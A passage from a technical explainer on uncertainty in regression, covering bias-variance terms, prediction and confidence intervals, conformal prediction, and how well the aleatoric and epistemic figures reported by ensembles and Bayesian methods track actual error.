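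### Reducible by which action?

Whether a term in the decomposition is reducible depends on the action taken. Fitting a quadratic removes the squared bias that remains when more cases are added. Neither action lowers the noise variance, but a new feature may.

Calling an error irreducible can obscure ways to reduce it. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* classes measurement error and uncontrolled variation in synthesis as irreducible, but a better instrument would reduce the measurement error, and tighter control of the process would reduce the variation. *Learning molecular determinants of selective small-molecule partitioning across biomolecular condensates* suggests taking more measurements where epistemic uncertainty dominates and more precise measurements where noise dominates.

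Even then, the largest term isn't always the best one to work on, because actions differ in cost and the benefit of one can depend on another. Starting from a line with one observation per input, switching to a quadratic raises the error by 0.111, and collecting three more observations at each input lowers it by 0.5. Doing both lowers it by 0.639, more than the 0.389 obtained by adding the separate effects. The quadratic raises the error with one observation per input but lowers it with four, although it changes the squared bias by the same amount in both cases.

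## Turning the three terms into a prediction interval

A physician who learns that a prediction has an expected squared error of 1.528 doesn't know what range of outcomes to expect. A prediction interval gives such a range, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The three terms are not enough to construct one, because their sum is an average squared distance, which doesn't determine the shape of the error distribution. The sum also combines bias and variance into one number, although they affect an interval differently.

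### Shape and centre

The width of a 95% prediction interval depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as on the expected squared error. An error that is always +1 or −1 has an expected squared error of 1, and the range ±1 always contains it. A normal error with mean zero and variance 1 has the same expected squared error, but ±1 contains it only 68% of the time, and a 95% range has to extend to ±1.96. If the shape is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of errors lie within √20 = 4.47 times the root of the expected squared error, and no smaller multiple guarantees this for every shape. At x = 0 in the straight-line example, the root is √1.528 = 1.236, so the guaranteed range is ±5.53, compared with ±2.42 for a normal error with mean zero.

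However, the fitted prediction at x = 0 is 0.667 too high on average, and the error varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.083) = 1.041. From here on, let the noise in the example be normal. The range ±2.42 then happens to contain 95.3% of outcomes, but 4.6% fall below it and only 0.15% above, because bias shifts all the errors in one direction. An analyst who knew the bias would subtract 0.667 from the prediction and use ±2.04, which is 16% shorter and misses equally often on both sides.

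### The interval for linear regression

The textbook 95% prediction interval for least squares is

f̂(x) ± t σ̂ √(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

Here σ̂² is the residual variance and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. Moving σ̂ inside the root gives √(σ̂² + σ̂²x′(X′X)⁻¹x). The first term estimates the noise variance and the second estimates the variance of the fitted line. The formula has no term for squared bias because it assumes the true relationship is a straight line.

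For the twelve outcomes in the running example, the residual variance was 1.167 and the fitted line predicted 0.567 at x = 0. The noise part is 1.167, the estimation part is 1.167/12 = 0.097, and the square root of their sum is 1.124. The t multiplier for a 95% interval with ten degrees of freedom is 2.228, so the interval is 0.567 ± 2.505, or −1.94 to 3.07. If the analyst had known σ² exactly, the multiplier would have been 1.96. The t multiplier is 14% larger to allow for error in σ̂, which is not one of the three terms.

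If the line is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, this interval has exactly 95% coverage at every x and for any sample size. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as a special feature of the normal linear model. The 95% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, with a new training set and a new outcome each time. The interval from a single training set can have higher or lower coverage. For example, a new outcome at x = 0 has a 97.3% chance of falling between −1.94 and 3.07.

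According to Penn State's *3 SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, the prediction interval depends strongly on normal errors, while an interval for the mean outcome depends on them much less in large samples. The fitted line averages many outcomes, which makes its error nearly normal, but the noise in a single new outcome isn't averaged. If the noise were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, it would have variance 1, but the 95% interval of ±1.96 would contain all of it.

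### Variances add, widths do not

In the straight-line example, the terms add as variances but not as standard deviations. When Gruber and colleagues say that total uncertainty has no additive split, even in this simple model, they mean the width of the prediction interval, which depends on a square root.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the analyst estimates a mean from four outcomes, so the variance of the prediction is 0.25. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The total standard deviation is therefore 1.118, which is less than 1.5, the sum of the separate standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If the analyst knows the noise variance, the half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96 for the noise alone, 0.98 for the estimation error and 2.19 for both together.

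Learning the mean perfectly would therefore shorten the half-width by 0.23. Estimation uncertainty accounts for 0.23 of the half-width if the analyst counts it after the noise and 0.98 if the analyst counts it first, but its share of the variance is 20% in either order. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as a variance, so the additive split does exist on the scale they use. An analyst who wants to report shares should calculate them from the variances and use the width only for the total.

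### Coverage when the line is wrong

As the number of observations at each of the three inputs grows, the variance of the fitted line approaches zero and the line converges to 2/3 + x. The residual variance approaches 1.222 because it includes the average squared bias of 0.222 as well as the noise variance. The nominal 95% half-width therefore approaches 1.96 × √1.222 = 2.167.

At x = 0 the interval runs from −1.50 to 2.83, and the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1. About 6.7% of outcomes fall below the interval and 0.2% above it, so the coverage is 93.1%. At x = −1 and x = 1 the bias is half as large and the coverage is 96.0%.

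| Interval, with very many observations | Half-width | Coverage at x = 0 | Coverage at x = ±1 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, residual variance 1.222 | 2.167 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| Line, true noise variance 1 | 1.960 | 89.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Quadratic, residual variance 1 | 1.960 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

On new cases, the first interval's overall coverage would be almost perfect, but its coverage would be wrong at every input because it treats bias as noise. Replacing the residual variance with the true noise variance makes the overall coverage worse, because the interval then doesn't account for bias. The residual variance can therefore be better suited to an interval around a biased prediction, even though it overestimates the noise.

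The average is close to 95% partly because the bias is small. If the true mean were x + 5x², the half-width would be 5.02 and the average coverage 98.4%. The average also depends on the mix of inputs. In the original example, it falls to 93.7% if 80% of new cases have x = 0. If the analyst extends the line to x = 2, where it is 3.33 too low, an interval with the same half-width covers 12% of outcomes.

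*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) proposes choosing the multiplier from the data instead of from the t distribution. In large samples, this gives the right average coverage even when the model is wrong. But it can't correct the interval at a given x, because the fitted value still estimates the best line rather than μ(x).

### An interval for the conditional mean

Sometimes the analyst wants a range for the average outcome μ(x) and not for one patient's outcome. A confidence interval for μ(x) leaves out the noise part under the root:

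f̂(x) ± t σ̂ √(x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

For the twelve outcomes, this interval is 0.567 ± 0.695 at x = 0, or −0.13 to 1.26. It barely contains the true value, 0, and intervals from other training sets of this size would contain that value only a little over half the time.

More data makes the confidence interval's coverage worse. With forty observations at each input, the interval is typically about 0.667 ± 0.20 and almost never contains the true value, 0. As the sample grows, the interval keeps shrinking around 0.667 until it always excludes the true value. The prediction interval lost only two percentage points of coverage at x = 0 because it includes the noise, which is wide compared with the bias. The confidence interval doesn't include the noise, so the same bias reduces its coverage much more.

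A confidence band is meant to contain the whole curve μ, so it fails if it misses μ at even one input. In a large sample, a band around the straight line would contain μ near x = ±0.816, where the average line crosses the curve, but miss it at x = 0.

One response is to change which quantity the interval is meant to cover. *On regression with estimated covariates and conditional effects given the propensity score* (2026) says that intervals around estimators tuned for low squared error should be read as intervals for a smoothed version of the curve. On that reading, 0.667 ± 0.20 is a good interval for the best line's value at x = 0. This description is accurate, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted μ(0).

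Another option is to estimate μ(0) from the repeated outcomes at x = 0, which gives a valid interval whatever the shape of μ. The four outcomes average −0.2, and with the pure-error variance of 0.904 the interval is −0.2 ± 1.08, over 50% wider than the one from the line.

### Undersmoothing and bias correction

When inputs are continuous, statisticians estimate μ(x) from nearby cases, as the moving average in an earlier section did. With the best window, the moving average's squared bias is a quarter of its variance, so its bias is half its standard error at every sample size. With 1,000 cases between −1 and 1, the bias is 0.029 and the standard error is 0.058.

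Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, calculate how the ratio affects coverage. With the best window for prediction, an interval of 1.96 standard errors contains μ(x) 92.1% of the time instead of 95%. If the window is 50% wider than that, coverage falls to 71.9%. The best window for prediction is therefore too wide for an ordinary confidence interval, even with unlimited data. Calonico, Cattaneo and Farrell (2015), in *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference*, note that most popular software nevertheless used that window by default.

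Undersmoothing means choosing a narrower window. Halving the window in the example cuts the bias to a quarter and raises the standard error by 41%, so the bias falls to 0.09 standard errors and the coverage rises to 94.9%. The half-width grows from 0.114 to 0.161. Undersmoothing works only if μ doesn't curve much more sharply than the analyst expects. If μ curved 5.7 times as sharply, the bias would again be half a standard error and the coverage 92.1%. Armstrong and Kolesár argue more generally that undersmoothing appears to avoid an assumption about smoothness but implicitly relies on one.

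Bias correction keeps the wider window, estimates the bias and subtracts it. For the moving average, the bias is w²/6 times the second derivative of μ, so the analyst has to estimate that derivative, and this estimate is also noisy. Earlier theory favoured undersmoothing, but Calonico and colleagues attribute this to standard errors that ignored the noise in the bias estimate. They prove that if the standard errors include this noise, as in the method now known as robust bias correction, coverage is at least as accurate as with undersmoothing, and more accurate if μ is smoother than the basic method requires.

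The ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because its resamples don't reproduce the bias correctly. Cavaliere, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved inference for nonparametric regression and regression-discontinuity designs*, adjust the bootstrap so that it corrects the bias implicitly. Their intervals are 14–17% shorter than the usual robust ones, depending on how the method weights nearby cases, and have the same coverage in large samples. For the common method that fits a line to the nearby cases, the theory assumes that μ has a continuous second derivative near x.

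Armstrong and Kolesár prefer to leave the estimate alone and widen the interval. If the analyst can state a limit on the second derivative, the interval extends 2.18 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which gives a half-width of 0.127 in the example. Estimating this limit from the data would forfeit the coverage guarantee, so they advise choosing it from knowledge of the subject and trying several values.

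The choice can change a conclusion. In 1965 the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money from Head Start, a federal programme. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality on either side of the poverty cutoff and estimated that the help prevented 1.1 to 1.9 deaths per 100,000, a large effect compared with the average of 2.15 in counties that received no help. They ignored bias when calculating their intervals. Armstrong and Kolesár found much more uncertainty, unless one assumes that mortality follows an almost straight line on each side of the cutoff.

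An assumption about shape can replace one about smoothness. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) builds bands for curves that only rise or only bend one way. These shapes are often plausible when the input is a dose. If the true curve rises and then falls, a band that assumes it only rises has no coverage guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

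Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, gives intervals for new outcomes without assuming that the model is right or the noise normal. The simplest version splits the data into two parts:

1. Fit any model to the first part.
2. Calculate the absolute error of its prediction for each case in the second part, the calibration set.
3. With k calibration cases, take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.95(k + 1), rounded up.
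4. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration cases, the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the half-width. This argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It fails if the population changes after calibration.

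The method needs at least 19 calibration cases to give a finite 95% interval. With six, the required rank is seven, which exceeds the number of cases, so the interval is infinite. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 99 cases, the coverage from a single set varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

The guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* stresses. An analyst who always predicted 10 in the straight-line example would get an interval from −1.44 to 21.44 at every input, which would contain 95% of outcomes. For the fitted line, the half-width in a very large sample is 2.161, almost the same as the regression formula's 2.167. This interval covers 93.0% of outcomes at x = 0 and 96.0% at x = ±1.

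Conformal prediction achieves this without separating noise, variance and bias. A correct line with a noise variance of 1.216 would give the same half-width of 2.161, so the analyst can't tell from the interval whether a richer model is needed. *CREDO* (2026) notes that standard conformal scores don't explicitly reflect epistemic uncertainty, and that intervals can look overconfident where training cases are sparse, even if the average coverage is right. It proposes intervals that widen in such places and divides their width into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For the reason given above, any such division needs a convention about the order in which the parts are counted.

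Knowing the terms still helps shorten the interval. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with guaranteed average coverage, a conformal method that ranks outcomes by how improbable they are given x has the shortest average length. This method requires the true distribution of outcomes at each x. In the example, an analyst who fitted a quadratic would need a half-width of only 1.96 and would have 95% coverage at every input.

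### Coverage at each input

Intervals with the right average coverage can still be too short for a group of patients. If x takes only a few values, the analyst can calibrate separately at each one. For the straight line in a very large sample, this gives half-widths of 2.33 at x = 0 and 2.06 at x = ±1, with 95% coverage at all three inputs. The noise is the same everywhere, so the interval at x = 0 is longer only because the bias is larger there, and it is still centred in the wrong place.

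With a continuous input, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at each x in every population. Suppose one case in a million has x exactly equal to 0.3 and an outcome of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 cases would miss all such cases 99.9% of the time and would then look like a sample from an ordinary population. Because the guarantee also covers the unusual population, the interval at x = 0.3 must contain 1,000 in at least 94.9% of samples from the ordinary one. The same argument works for any other outcome and for even rarer cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the interval must therefore have infinite length at least 95% of the time, even if the actual population is smooth and simple.

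Tibshirani and colleagues derive the same limit from classical results on hypothesis tests. If outcomes have a fixed range, the interval must span at least 95% of that range on average. As with Barber's intervals for the probability of a "yes", an analyst could produce intervals just as short without looking at the data.

Analysts can settle for coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, by calibrating separately in each. Every group then needs at least 19 calibration cases, and coverage can still be uneven inside a group. To get closer to coverage at each x, analysts must assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with x. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a large literature on such methods. They average over neighbourhoods that shrink as the sample grows, and their coverage at each x reaches 95% only in the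 limit.

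## Judging the aleatoric and epistemic figures that a model reports

Software packages usually calculate the aleatoric and epistemic figures they print beside a prediction using the posterior variance split, which needs only the model's output. The two parts of the split resemble the noise variance and the error above the noise, but they average over different things.

### Two calculations side by side

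A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Conditioning on the training set turns the prior into a posterior, which gives the plausibility of each parameter setting θ in light of the data. Each setting predicts a mean m(x, θ) and a noise variance v(x, θ) for the outcome. If Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the model's own prediction, the law of total variance gives

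Var(Ŷ | x, D) = E[v(x, θ)] + Var(m(x, θ))

with both terms on the right taken over the posterior. Packages label the average predicted noise "aleatoric" and the variance of the predicted means "epistemic". The exact posterior of a large neural network takes too much computing to find, so practitioners approximate it or treat the members of an ensemble as draws from it.

Suppose the two networks in an ensemble predict means of 0.4 and 0.8 at some x, with noise variances of 1.2 and 1.4. The aleatoric figure is 1.3, the epistemic figure is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total is 1.34.

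| | Bias-variance decomposition | Posterior variance split |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the training set, the seed and the new outcome | the model, among those plausible given one training set, and the outcome it predicts |
| What stays fixed | x, μ(x) and σ²(x) | x and the training set |
| Role of the truth | enters the noise variance and the bias | none |
| What the analyst can do | estimate the terms, with difficulty | calculate them from the model's output |

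The split has no bias term because it measures spread around the model's own average prediction. Under the two-network ensemble's predictive distribution, the expected squared error of any prediction a is 1.3 + 0.04 + (0.6 − a)². The ensemble predicts 0.6, so the last term is zero. The actual expected squared error of that prediction is σ²(x) + (0.6 − μ(x))², which depends on the true noise variance and mean. If μ(x) were 6 instead of 0.6, the ensemble trained on the same data would still report 1.3 and 0.04.

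In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that someone could achieve if their beliefs were correct. For squared error, this is the variance of the outcome under those beliefs, and for log loss it is the entropy. They stress that beliefs can match reality poorly, so a model's uncertainty is separate from its accuracy.

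Bickford Smith and colleagues also object to reading the two parts as the amounts of uncertainty that more data would and wouldn't remove. With finite data, the parts are only estimates of those amounts, and they can be far off. The paper the objection comes from uses entropy, but the same is true of variance. For example, someone who has never tossed a certain coin might consider every probability of heads, p, equally plausible. The predicted variance of the next toss is then 0.25, of which the average of p(1 − p) is 0.167 and the variance of p is 0.083. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave a variance of 0.25, so none of the uncertainty was reducible. If p is 0.99, they will leave about 0.01, so nearly all of it was reducible. The reported 0.083 is the average reduction over all the values of p that this person considers possible.

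### When posterior variance includes the bias

A Bayesian can reply that the posterior variance already allows for bias, so it doesn't need a separate bias term. The earlier example of multiplying a sample mean by 0.8 shows how. Suppose the prior for the true mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst has four observations with normal noise of variance 1. Precisions (reciprocals of variances) add, so the posterior precision is 1 + 4 = 5 and the posterior variance is 0.20. The posterior mean is 4/5 of the sample mean, the same shrunken estimate as before.

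| True mean | Variance of the estimate | Squared bias | Expected squared distance from the truth | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Average over the prior | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The figures in the last row agree because both are the average squared distance between estimate and truth, 0.20, over many true means drawn from the prior and four observations drawn for each. Grouping the draws by true mean gives this average as variance plus squared bias, averaged over the prior, while grouping them by sample gives it as the posterior variance, averaged over samples. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that, for a Bayesian predictor under squared error, the posterior variance is the expected excess error over the best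 possible prediction, with the expectation taken over the posterior.

Posterior variance therefore covers bias on average if the prior matches the distribution of true means, but it doesn't cover the bias for each true mean. If the true mean is 3, the expected squared distance is 0.52, while the reported figure is still 0.20. Posterior variance also understates the average squared distance if the prior is too narrow. If the true means had a variance of 9, the squared bias would average 0.36 and the squared distance 0.52.

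An analyst can sometimes detect a bad prior from the data. Under the prior above, sample means have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so a sample mean at least 3 away from zero would occur less than 1% of the time and should prompt the analyst to recheck the prior. More data also reduces the prior's influence. With forty observations and a true mean of 3, the posterior variance is 0.024 and the expected squared distance is 0.029.

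When the model class is wrong, the posterior variance can be much smaller than the actual squared error, and more data does not close the gap. Suppose the straight-line analyst knows that the noise variance is 1 and uses a flat prior, which favours no intercept or slope over any other. The posterior variance of the line's value at x = 0 is then 1/12 = 0.083, the same as the variance of the fitted value over training sets, but the expected squared distance of the fitted value from the truth is 0.528. With forty observations at each input, the posterior variance falls to 0.008 and the expected squared distance to 0.453. The gap remains because the prior gives every curved function a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

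### Eight methods against retrained networks

Jiménez and colleagues compared the figures reported by eight methods with the variance of networks retrained on new data. They drew x between 0 and 1, with most values near 1, and set the true mean to sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), the rapidly oscillating function from earlier sections. They computed the reference variance from the same grid of 20 data sets and ten seeds as before.

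The methods include the deep ensemble and the bootstrap ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off random units each time it predicts. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates draws from the posterior itself. Evidential regression trains a single network to output a distribution over means and variances. The last method is a Gaussian process with a variance output.

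| Method | Epistemic figure, 100 cases | Epistemic figure, 500 cases | Average bias (not squared), 100 cases | Average bias (not squared), 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
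| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |

With 100 cases, the average estimates from three methods exceed the reference, and two still do with 500, although Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods fall systematically below it. The true means all lie between −1 and 1, so average variances of 2.1 and 4.2 are clearly too large. On the taxi data, the reported figures ranged from 0.0055 to 0.1148, and three of the seven methods were above the reference of 0.0129. The advice to treat reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on what is reducible fits the results for ensembles and dropout in these tests, but not those for Hamiltonian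 Monte Carlo or the Laplace approximation.

The table gives bias in the units of the outcome and variance in squared units, so the twentyfold ratio between the deep ensemble's bias (0.147) and its epistemic figure (0.007) is not a like-for-like comparison. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the ensemble's average squared bias with 100 cases is at least 0.147² = 0.022, about three times the epistemic figure. Even this may be too high, because the ensembles' bias figures come from only five runs and probably contain some leftover variance. The retrained networks' bias of 0.084 gives a lower bound of 0.007, equal to the ensemble's entire epistemic figure. Both bounds still support the conclusion that a sizeable bias is missing from the reported figure.

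When the number of cases rose from 100 to 500, the average gap between the deep ensemble's aleatoric figure and the true noise level fell from 0.235 to 0.122. For evidential regression, the gap grew from 0.751 to 0.967.

A Bayesian could object to the choice of reference. The reference measures only how much one kind of network varies over training sets, whereas a posterior variance is supposed to include expected squared bias as well. The posterior variance of 0.20, for example, includes 0.04 of expected squared bias on top of 0.16 of variance over training sets. A Gaussian process is also a different predictor from the reference networks, with its own variance over training sets. A fairer test of a Bayesian method would compare its figure with a posterior that is known to be correct.

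### Conditioning on the sample in hand

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built such a test. Their more basic objection to the reference that Jiménez and colleagues used is that it averages over training sets the analyst never saw, so it ignores how well the actual training set covers x.

For example, suppose half of all training sets contain one case with inputs x and half contain seven, the noise variance is 1, and the analyst predicts the average outcome of those cases. The variance over training sets is (1 + 1/7)/2 = 0.571. The expected squared distance from the true mean is 1 for an analyst with one case and 0.143 for an analyst with seven, so neither should report 0.571. Holding the inputs fixed, as the regression formula does, would give each analyst the right figure without a prior. Wizgall and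 colleagues also want to condition on the observed outcomes, which requires a prior.

Their alternative, posterior risk, is the expected loss of the prediction actually in use, averaged over the true functions that remain plausible given the sample. They take those functions from a "reference posterior", which comes from the process that generated the data and not from the model under test. Write m(x) for the reference posterior's average of μ(x). Under squared error,

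posterior risk = E[σ²(x)] + Var(μ(x)) + (f̂(x) − m(x))²

where E and Var run over the reference posterior. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap. It grows when a model has the wrong prior, the wrong form or poor training. The epistemic part of posterior risk is the variance plus this gap.

In the shrinkage example, suppose the four observations average 1, so the posterior mean is 0.8 and the posterior variance is 0.20. An analyst who predicts 0.8 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.20. Predicting the sample mean raises it to 0.20 + 0.2² = 0.24, and always predicting 0 raises it to 0.84. If the true mean is 1, the sample mean is right, and a measure based only on distance from the truth would be zero. Wizgall and colleagues reject that measure because the analyst can't know from four observations that the guess was lucky.

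The deployment gap resembles bias, but it compares one prediction with the best prediction available given the sample, whereas bias compares the average prediction with the truth. In large samples, the gap can be close to the squared bias. In the straight-line example, if the reference posterior allows for curvature, the posterior mean at x = 0 approaches 0 as the sample grows, the line's prediction approaches 0.667, and the gap approaches the squared bias of 0.444.

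Posterior risk replaces the unknown truth with a prior, which must be correct, and nobody can guarantee a correct prior for real patients or taxi trips. Wizgall and colleagues therefore offer it as a standard for testing methods, not something to calculate in practice.

### Seventeen methods with a known posterior

Wizgall and colleagues made the prior correct by generating the outcomes themselves. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets (908 to 53,940 rows), drew a true function from a known prior, added noise with a known variance, and conditioned the same prior on the resulting training set. A thousand draws from that posterior gave the correct uncertainties at each test input. They used three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees and small neural networks), four patterns of noise and two patterns of training coverage. Combining these with the 13 data sets gave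 312 tasks, and they ran each with ten seeds.

They scored 17 methods by the rank correlation between reported and correct uncertainty across test inputs, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. Two methods built on Gaussian processes did best on both. Evidential regression was again among the worst. So was DEUP, which uses a second model to predict the first one's error, even though the error it is trained to predict includes the effects of a wrong model. The noise in individual squared errors may be part of the reason.

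Every method's epistemic figure followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which is the posterior variance plus the deployment gap. The figures agreed only weakly with the squared distance from the one true function, but this test is limited. Even a perfect posterior variance would correlate poorly with a single squared error at each input, because the size of that error depends on chance.

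The ranking of the methods was fairly stable when Wizgall and colleagues changed the prior, although a method did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like its own. The benchmark covers only regression. Its neural-network prior has a single layer of 50 units, so it may favour smoother functions than larger networks would produce.

Rank correlations also don't measure whether the epistemic figures are the right size. A method whose figures were all a hundred times too small could still have a correlation of 1. Wizgall and colleagues chose ranks because many uses need only an ordering, such as picking the 50 scans that a radiologist should check. But a prediction interval depends on the size of the figures, and a high score in this benchmark is not evidence that the sizes are correct.

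One cause of poor rankings may be that a network can map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same internal features as a training case, which makes any uncertainty figure computed from those features too low. Wizgall and colleagues found evidence for this when they retrained eight neural-network methods with spectral normalisation, a constraint that helps a network keep distant inputs apart. For the four methods that compute their epistemic figure from a single network's features, the figure's correlation with the full epistemic uncertainty rose by about 0.1. The quality of the figures from ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between models, did not change.

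### Figures that rise and fall together

A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the aleatoric and epistemic figures of many methods. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues took this as a sign that both figures measure the same thing. But the correct aleatoric and epistemic values can also be correlated, because noisier outcomes make the mean harder to learn.

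Wizgall and colleagues found that the correct epistemic and aleatoric values, posterior variance and noise variance, had an average rank correlation of 0.42 across their tasks. The deep ensemble's two figures had a slightly lower correlation of 0.36 on the same tasks. For one tree-based method the correlation was 1.00, so its epistemic figure ranked the inputs exactly as its aleatoric figure did. A high correlation is therefore a reason for suspicion only when it exceeds the correlation between the correct values for the same data.

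Researchers more often judge epistemic figures by how well they work on a task, such as detecting inputs from a different population. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on data sets where many people had labelled each item, using the spread of labels to approximate the true distribution. Some methods ranked first on one task and last on another. Even when everything is known, different tasks require different quantities. For example, the best score for detecting inputs from another population is the ratio of the two populations' densities at x, which does not depend on prediction error.

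The difference between noise and excess error matters when a model can decline to answer. Suppose patient A has a noise variance of 1 and an excess error of 0.1, and patient B has 0.2 and 0.5. If a clinic wants the smallest errors on the cases it keeps, it should refer A, whose total expected error is 1.1, compared with 0.7 for B. It should refer B if it wants to avoid errors that a better model wouldn't make, because B has the larger excess error. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a clinic limits both total and excess error, the best rule puts a threshold on a weighted sum of noise and excess error, with at least as much weight on the excess error.

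Wizgall and colleagues found a similar dependence within one task. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic figures to pick out red ones. When all the red wines were included, the methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark, but almost any measure of distance from the training data would have identified the red wines. After they matched red and white wines on that distance, the benchmark's two best methods did little better than chance, and ensembles did best.

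### Testing the spread against outcomes

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for yes-or-no outcomes that needs neither a prior nor retraining. The test groups cases for which the ensemble's members make the same set of predictions. The ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if, in every group, the average prediction equals the share of cases with a "yes". Hoarau shows that this holds exactly when, in every group, the variance of the members' predictions equals their average squared distance from the actual share.

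Suppose the two members of an ensemble predict recovery probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for a group of patients, so the variance of their predictions is 0.01. If 70% of the group recover, the average squared distance of the predictions from 0.7 is also 0.01, and the ensemble passes. If 80% recover, the squared distances from 0.8 are 0.04 and 0, which average 0.02, and the ensemble fails.

Hoarau presents this as complementary to the view of Jiménez and colleagues, who hold that epistemic uncertainty cannot be fully estimated because the bias is unknown. Hoarau replies that reported uncertainty "locally can be trusted" when a model passes the test, and proves that in a calibrated model the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond that in the average prediction.

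The test supports less trust than that phrase suggests, because the size of the spread cancels out. The members' average squared distance from the actual share always equals their variance plus the squared distance between their average prediction and that share, so subtracting the variance leaves only that second squared distance. If the two members had predicted 0.5 and 0.9, their variance would have been 0.04, four times as large, but the ensemble would still have passed with 70% recovering. The spread matters only for deciding which cases belong in the same group.

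Grouping can also hide bias at individual inputs. If half the patients in the group have a 0.5 chance of recovery and half have a 0.9 chance, 70% recover, so an ensemble with an average prediction of 0.7 passes the test even though it is off by 0.2 for every patient. Hoarau notes that the definitions differ, since the test uses the share of outcomes among cases with the same predictions, while Jiménez and colleagues measure bias against the true chance at each x.

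The test is still useful for checking the average prediction within finer groups than usual. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data for which its straight boundary between classes was correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs for which that boundary was wrong, it was among the worst of the methods the test is meant for. With a large ensemble, exact groups become tiny, so the analyst has to merge cases with similar predictions.

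### Whether a fixed bias is an uncertainty

Alamri and colleagues accept that reported figures miss the bias and deny that this is a fault. They start from what they call subjective risk, which reverses the usual roles: the outcome comes from the model, and the truth takes the place of the prediction. For the two-network ensemble with an average prediction of 0.6, suppose the true mean is 0. The average squared distance between 0 and an outcome drawn from a randomly chosen network is

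0.6² + 0.04 + 1.3 = 1.70

The terms are a squared bias, the disagreement between the networks, and the average predicted noise. Packages report the last two, so the usual "total uncertainty" of 1.34 is the subjective risk without the bias. Other losses give other familiar pairs of figures in the same way. Alamri and colleagues call the bias "external grounding". Calculating it requires the truth, which the model doesn't have, so they don't count it in the model's uncertainty. They therefore think it should be no surprise that epistemic figures follow variance and not bias.

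With the same data and networks, whether the disagreement counts as epistemic also depends on what the analyst deploys. If the analyst will pick one of the two networks at random, the 0.04 is uncertainty about which one, so it counts as epistemic. If the analyst deploys their average as a single model, that model predicts outcomes with a variance of 1.34 and has no members to disagree, so by the usual convention all of that variance is aleatoric.

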